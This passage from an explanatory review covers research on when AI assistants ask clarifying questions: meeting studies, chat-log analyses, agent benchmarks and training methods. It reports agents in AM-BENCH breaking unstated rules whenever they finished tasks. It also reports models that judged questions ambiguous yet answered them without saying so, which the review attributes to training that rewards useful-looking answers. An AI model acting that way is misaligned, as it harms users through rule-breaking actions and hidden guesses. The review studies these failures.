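The best check on that worry is a study of 18 working meetings with 43 participants, mostly research discussions among people who already worked together. The meetings lasted 35 minutes on average. Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and IoA-Prober-8B each wrote a set of questions from the anonymised transcript, this time without any profiles. Participants answered all three sets alone, without knowing which model wrote each set. They then saw the questions they had answered differently, and marked each as a genuine hidden disagreement or as invalid, for example because the meeting had already covered it.

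| Model | Disagreements per meeting confirmed by at least one person | Confirmed by a majority | Confirmed by everyone | Votes for best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 9 |
| IoA-Prober-8B | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 27 |

The trained model did best on every measure, and its lead is too large to plausibly be chance. It evidently learned something that applies to people as well as to simulated participants.

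The number of hidden disagreements per meeting is less certain. The main figure, 2.89, counts a disagreement if even one participant confirmed it. Liu and colleagues argue that the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who can recognise the difference. That is reasonable for a case like Torch, but one person may also confirm a disagreement too readily. Even by the strictest count, 1.22 per meeting, questions usually exposed a disagreement that everyone present accepted as genuine and previously unvoiced.

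It is harder to tell whether people held these different views before they saw the questions. Someone who has never thought about what "finished" means still has to choose an option, and two such people may choose differently. Their answers would then reveal an open question rather than a misunderstanding or an illusion of agreement, though raising that question might be just as useful. The study also didn't follow the teams afterwards to find out whether the disagreements would have caused trouble.

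When IoA-Prober-8B revealed a difference, participants judged it valid 94.5% of the time. This figure excludes questions that everyone answered the same way, although those take just as long to answer.

### Teams of AI agents

Liu and colleagues also tested whether resolving hidden disagreements improves the work of teams of AI agents. The teams worked on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming tasks, and HiddenBench, a set of 65 scenarios in which each agent has information the others lack and the team has to combine it. After the agents had talked, a model wrote questions about their discussion, and each agent answered separately. If their answers differed, the agents discussed the difference before finishing the task.

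With teams of Qwen3-8B agents, questions from IoA-Prober-8B raised the success rate from 24.6% to 35.4% on HiddenBench and from 21.6% to 25.0% on the programming tasks. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents improved from 66.2% to 73.8% on HiddenBench and from 28.4% to 31.1% on the programming tasks. Each gain was only four to seven more problems solved, but every team the researchers tried improved on both kinds of problem.

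In one comparison on HiddenBench, some Qwen3-8B agents answered questions, while others looked through their own discussion for hidden disagreements. At least one agent in every team that looked for disagreements reported a possible one. These teams talked for an average of 7.45 extra rounds, but their success rate rose by only 1.6 points. The teams that answered questions talked for 1.74 extra rounds and gained 10.8 points. Little of the extra talk among agents told to look for disagreements seems to have concerned the differences that mattered.

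### One user and one assistant

None of these experiments involved a user giving instructions to an assistant. In the meetings, an outside model questioned people about each other, and in the agent teams every participant was a model. Applying the method to the Phoenix request is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. The assistant would both take part in the conversation and write the question. Before acting, it would decide on its own interpretation, offer that as one option, and let the user choose, for example between "your trip to Arizona" and "something else".

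This could be easier than finding a disagreement between two people. The detector in a meeting has to guess what both people mean and put the two meanings under different options. An assistant already has one of the meanings, its own, and the user can reject it even if the right one isn't listed. An answer of "something else" would therefore reveal the mistake even to an assistant that had never heard of the billing project. The user could then name the project or begin a short word meaning negotiation.

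Designers of assistants that write database queries have used options like these for years. *What Do You Mean by That?* (2020) favoured them because picking one is easier for most users than explaining a term. *AmbiSQL* (2025) adds an "Others" option, where users can type a meaning the system missed.

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort users save when a model offers options for each doubtful phrase instead of asking questions in ordinary conversation. In one example, the question is how many GitHub issues people "opened" in 2025, which may or may not include reopened issues. The model o4-mini produced the intended result 42% of the time with options and 44% with conversation. The options required about half as much effort, according to a score based on how much text a simulated user had to read and write. Real users in a separate study also reported less mental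 demand and frustration with the options.

But an assistant often leaves out a possible meaning. GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, found every doubtful phrase and every valid interpretation in only 41% of Hu and colleagues' tasks. GPT-5 did so in up to 61%, but almost always added invalid interpretations. These models could inspect the database that limited what a phrase might mean. An assistant may have nothing comparable to consult for a private project name, so the "something else" option is essential.

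An assistant can sometimes show the results of two interpretations instead of asking a question. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, use the phrase "average rental price per day" as an example. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. All four models in the study averaged the daily prices, and two didn't mention that there was a choice. Xu and colleagues had models list the possible interpretations and calculate an answer for each. Across 100 requests, a simulated user needed 35 to 41 fewer turns with this method than with a clarifying question.

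Their simulated user always recognised the interpretation it had in mind, but people in the REVOIR study sometimes failed to recognise theirs. A user in a hurry might also accept whichever option the assistant seems to favour. Liu and colleagues' participants were protected from this because they answered alone. An assistant could provide some of the same protection by recording its own choice without showing it to the user.

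It may also be possible to find some differences without questioning anyone. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) compares how a word such as "enthusiastic" in a prompt changes a model's writing with how people expect it to. A developer could use this comparison to find words that a model tends to understand differently from most people. It would not reveal what one team means by "Phoenix", because that meaning is specific to the team.

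The remaining difficulty is choosing when to ask. IoA-Prober-8B wrote 4.5 questions per test conversation, and nearly half of them revealed nothing new. That may be acceptable after a 35-minute meeting that commits several people to a week's work, but it is far too much before every change to a calendar. The method therefore seems best suited to an assistant about to start a long task, when a few questions could prevent hours of work on the wrong thing.

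## Do assistants ask when they should, and does asking help?

Some early evidence that assistants seldom ask clarifying questions came from having a model take a person's place in recorded conversations.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used 300 conversations in which one person took an expert role: teaching English, giving emotional support, or persuading somebody to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message based on the conversation so far. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that build on something already understood, and bare acknowledgements such as "I see".

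GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, while the model did so in 0.6% of its own. In the other two sets of conversations, the model never asked for clarification.

People didn't ask often either, so timing matters at least as much as frequency. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement on timing with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For clarifying questions, the model's agreement with the human experts was almost exactly 0. Agreement between people on the emotional support conversations averaged about 0.38 across the three acts.

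Part of the cause seems to be *preference training*, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was trained in two stages, and ten versions were saved from each. Learning to imitate example conversations had no clear effect on agreement with people, but preference training steadily reduced it for all three acts. The final version acknowledged more than before and asked slightly fewer follow-up questions, so preference training didn't simply make the model use fewer grounding acts. In a second group of models, it reduced both the number of grounding acts and the agreement.

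Training data may discourage assistants from asking questions. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who judges one reply at a time sees the delay that a question causes but not the better answer that might follow.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions was not enough to fix this. It then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% for human supporters, but it still asked clarifying questions less often than people did, and at the wrong moments.

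### What real chat logs show

Those conversations were between people, with a model writing alternative replies that nobody answered. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined what happens when people really use an assistant. They took logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn using this scheme:

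| What the act does | Acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advances the conversation | Next relevant turn, acknowledgement, follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Reduces possible misunderstanding | Clarification, overresponse (giving more than the user asked for) | "Do you want a story or a plan to write one?" |
| Addresses a failure | Repair, reformulation, restart | "I meant JavaScript, not Python" |

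Assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. The study's main claim, that models are three times less likely than people to clarify, is based on this comparison, but users play a different role in the conversation than assistants do. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

How often users had to correct the assistant is more informative. These repairs made up 18% of users' turns with the AI assistants and 3% with the human ones. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, versus 5% for the human ones. The tasks differed, and people may bring vaguer requests to a chatbot. But if so, a good assistant would have asked more often than the human assistants in MultiWOZ did, and these AI assistants didn't.

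Users who addressed one failure often had to address another. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began with a user message that addressed a failure. After one such message, the next also addressed a failure 30% of the time. The first misunderstanding may have caused the second, or a difficult request may have caused both.

Shaikh and colleagues then tried to predict, before any assistant had replied to a request, whether the user's *next* message would advance the conversation, disambiguate or address a failure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the WildChat logs, with the corresponding label added after each user message. The trained model's AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini working from a few examples. The score is modest, but the task is hard because what a user says next normally depends on the reply.

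These predictions were also used to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. The assistant should clarify if the prediction is a repair or a disambiguation, ask a follow-up question if it is an advance, and otherwise answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They answered without a question on 96% of the requests that needed none, but asked the right kind of question on only 2% of the others.

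When the forecaster decided whether to add an instruction to ask, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose to 54%. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because forecasters of the same design, though trained on separate data, chose the test requests. Some requests also needed something other than a question, such as one for a prediction about a football match, where the model mainly lacked current information.

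### Judging a question ambiguous and answering it anyway

An assistant may fail to ask because it doesn't notice a problem, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate the two using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because three film versions each cast a different actress. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest.

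When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly. When asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked the most, sought it on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that the models can recognize ambiguity more often than their responses show, and attribute this to training that rewards useful-looking answers. This explanation fits the preference data above.

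However, several models also called more than half of the *clear* questions ambiguous. They leaned towards that label whatever the question was, so their judgements are weaker evidence of knowledge than they first appear. A model that asked every time it made this judgement would often interrupt users whose questions were clear. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. These models seem to have lacked both a reliable way to recognise ambiguity and the habit of asking when they did recognise it.

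Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But it made the models even less likely to ask, and it didn't help them recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models take the passages mainly as a sign that the question has an answer. This is a concern for local senses, because a search that returns the user's hotel booking in Phoenix would give the assistant even less reason to check whether "Phoenix" means the city.

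### Agents from 2026

More recent models do ask in some circumstances. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them as agents: GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.6-sol, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four *harnesses*, the software that assembles a model's context and carries out its actions. The 48 tasks included setting permissions on a directory and writing a report from an access log. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

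For example, the complete version of one task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file, while the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary. The ambiguous version of a scheduling task omits the rule against opening private material. An agent completes a task if it does what the complete version asked for, and succeeds if it also follows that version's constraints. The table averages three runs of every task with every combination of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

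| What the instructions lack | Completed | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

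In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, agents using the same models asked in 26.6%. A test of a model alone may therefore not predict how often a product built on it will ask.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate:

estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

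For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is how often the same agent succeeded on the complete version. A run in which the agent asked gets the result the agent would probably have achieved with full instructions. This assumes that the user's reply would supply everything missing, which is optimistic if the agent asked about only one of several gaps.

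Even on that assumption, asking recovers less than half of the loss. Asking helps most when the goal is missing and the agent has little idea what to produce. When constraints were missing, agents finished tasks as often as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule every time they finished.

The score of zero is harsh, since an agent can hardly follow a rule it has never seen. Still, the contrast suggests that agents ask more about a missing goal because it gets in the way of the work, whereas instructions with a missing rule seem complete. "Move Phoenix to next week" also seems complete, so an agent would probably treat it more like a missing constraint than a missing goal, and rarely ask.

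### When the user queries or corrects the assistant

If the assistant doesn't ask, the user can still question its work or correct it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how well this works, using 40 people and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to build the pattern from 24 similar-looking pieces by following the helper's messages. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board. The same pieces recurred across four successive puzzles, so a pair could settle on names for them and remember corrections.

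Pairs built the right pattern more often when the helper could see the board, but they didn't improve with practice. In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost a shared view talked more to make up for it. In this study, pairs without a shared view asked for clarification and corrected each other less often.

Poelitz and colleagues think that people stopped checking because the model did nothing useful with their attempts. In the message logs of one game without a shared view, the worker asked the model, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece, when it could have asked the worker to describe what they had built. In another game, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. They give examples but don't count how often this happened, and newer models may well behave differently.

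People also adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. The model sometimes mentioned the numbers that its software gave the pieces, and people started using these, writing "ID16" instead of describing a pattern. The model mostly kept to its own long descriptions. Similarly, in the tangram game, GPT-5 often failed to adopt the short names that people proposed. A team could cope with such an assistant by always writing "the billing project" instead of "Phoenix", but then only the users would be working to prevent misunderstandings.

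### Rewarding the right questions

If preference training discourages questions, different training might encourage them, but it is hard to decide what to reward. Rewarding every question would teach the assistant to ask even when it doesn't need to. If the reward depends only on the final result, it can't show whether a question helped, because the assistant might have succeeded without asking.

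Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by continuing the same conversation in two ways. The training software stops at some point in a conversation with a simulated user, whose goal is hidden from the agent. In some continuations, the agent asks about one particular thing, such as a travel date, and receives an answer. In others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

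g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the thing to ask about. Q is the average result after asking about *z*, and V is the average result of continuing without asking.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. If it picks the right flight in 9 of 10 continuations after asking when the user has to arrive, and in 5 of 10 without asking (invented numbers), that question is worth 0.4. Asking which airline the user prefers is worth 0, even though the answer reveals something about them. A needless question therefore has no value, or a negative value if it uses up a turn the agent needed or the test deducts points for each interaction.

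These comparisons train a small program, the *controller*, to predict what each possible question is worth. They also train the agent to choose questions and use the answers. A question's value changes during training, rising as the agent gets better at using the answer and falling as it gets better at working without it, so the software keeps making new comparisons throughout. When the agent is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue. This is value-of-information reasoning again, except that the model learns the values from experience instead of estimating them afresh for each request.

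The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its score on travel planning rose from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the best competing method reached 50.5%. On IN3, which tests whether a model asks about vague instructions and goes ahead with complete ones, its score rose from 65.7% to 84.0%, compared with 77.5% for the best competitor. The method had the highest average in all ten settings, although some leads were too small to mean much, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms support.

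The agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning without the controller, so most of the improvement came from the agent itself. But it often asked about only some of the missing details. On one set of incomplete requests, it asked about every missing detail in just 35% of the tasks.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. Each task starts with a very detailed description of a photograph. A model splits it into separate details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then questions a simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has the full description and instructions to reveal only what the assistant asks about. The assistant then writes its own description, and the reward is the share of the hidden details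 that a judge model finds in it.

Needless questions bring no direct penalty here, but the assistant gets only as many questions as there are hidden details, so each wasted question normally means it misses one detail. The software also compares 32 attempts at the same request and reinforces those that score above the average. If the assistant guesses a detail correctly in every attempt, that detail doesn't affect the comparison, so the assistant gains little from guessing the obvious.

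After training, the assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% with or without the training, so the gain came from better questions. Training it instead with a simulated user who could lose patience and stop answering at any point gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too.

Because the assistant was trained with a fixed number of questions, it learned what to ask but not when to stop. When it could choose, it tended to stop too soon, and the trained versions recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. CLEAT's method of comparing asking with continuing without asking is better suited to deciding when to stop.

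Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant with 76 people, which few studies of this kind do. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wished, up to 15. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. The images were also slightly closer to the photograph. However, the questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so people read and wrote more in total.

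Questions learned from a simulated user also worked with people, which is encouraging. But the task suited those questions because everyone could see the photograph and every question about it had an answer. A manager who hasn't decided what "qualified" means has nothing similar to consult for an answer.

### What being asked does to the user

Clarifying questions can improve an answer but still leave the user worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference that the user hadn't stated. Half the people answered two clarifying questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation, while the other half saw a recommendation straight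 away.

The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. A flawed recommendation would fit the answer but propose delivery in two weeks, even though the user needed the lock installed within one week.

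| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant better matched what they wanted and were more satisfied with it, but their general trust in it was no higher. They named the planted mistake in 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

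Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions had made the recommendations fit people's preferences better and left less to object to. This could explain why people accepted more of the correct recommendations, and perhaps some of the faulty ones too.

A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it was in the part that no question had covered. They named the mistake 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. Preference may partly explain the difference in acceptance here too, because the assistant chose at random in the part it hadn't asked about. But a poor fit doesn't directly explain why people would be better at noticing a broken requirement. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that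 asking people about a topic can make them less careful about it.

The same could happen with a calendar. Suppose a user says "Move Phoenix to next week," meaning a project, and the assistant thinks Phoenix is a trip. The assistant asks, "Would Tuesday or Thursday suit you better?", which makes sense for either one. The user picks Thursday, feels understood, and has less reason to check what the assistant moved. Asking "Should I change the hotel booking too?" would have revealed the mistake at once, although the assistant would not have asked it to check what "Phoenix" meant.

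### How much of this applies to local senses

Almost all of these tests use requests with a gap that a careful reader could find, such as a missing goal, a name that fits several films, or a description that leaves out the colour of the car. When a word has a local sense, however, the request looks complete and the word looks familiar.

"Phoenix" is closest to Su and Cardie's category of *identity*, where several things share one name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?" When explaining why a question was ambiguous, models cited identity more often than people did. That result may not carry over to "Phoenix", because a model could have read about the various Ben Stones, who are fictional characters, but not about the billing project. "Trademarks" is closer to their category of *scope*, which models cited much less often than people did.

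The training methods also don't teach assistants to question familiar words. Pranav M R and colleagues quote an example from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, in which Arthur says "city scene" and means skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth pictures landscaped gardens and colourful crowds. Their training wouldn't teach an assistant to notice this difference, because it hides some details and treats the remaining words in the request as information the assistant already has. A question about what "city scene" means would earn a reward only if the answer happened to include a hidden detail. CLEAT chooses its questions from a list that a separate component draws up, so an agent with "travel date" and "budget" on the list can't learn to ask whether Phoenix is a trip at all.

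A model could therefore score well on every test in this section without ever questioning a familiar word. Learning to act on doubt wouldn't be enough either, because Wu and Xiao found that models make stable errors on redefined words.

Training might instead teach an assistant which words to question even when nothing in the request suggests a second meaning. If some simulated users who typed "Phoenix" meant a project, and the possible questions included one about the name, CLEAT's comparisons would show the average value of asking it. An assistant might learn that city names are riskier to take literally in a work calendar than in a travel app. How well this worked would depend on how closely the mix of simulated users matched real ones, and none of these studies measures how often real users use a word in a local sense.

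A direct test would need pairs of users who type the same request, one meaning the city and the other the project. In some pairs, an earlier message or a calendar entry would show what each user meant, and the assistant should act without asking. The other pairs would have no such clue, and the assistant should ask if a mistake would be serious. An assistant that never asked would fail half of the users in the pairs without clues, and one that always asked would waste the time of users whose meaning was already clear.
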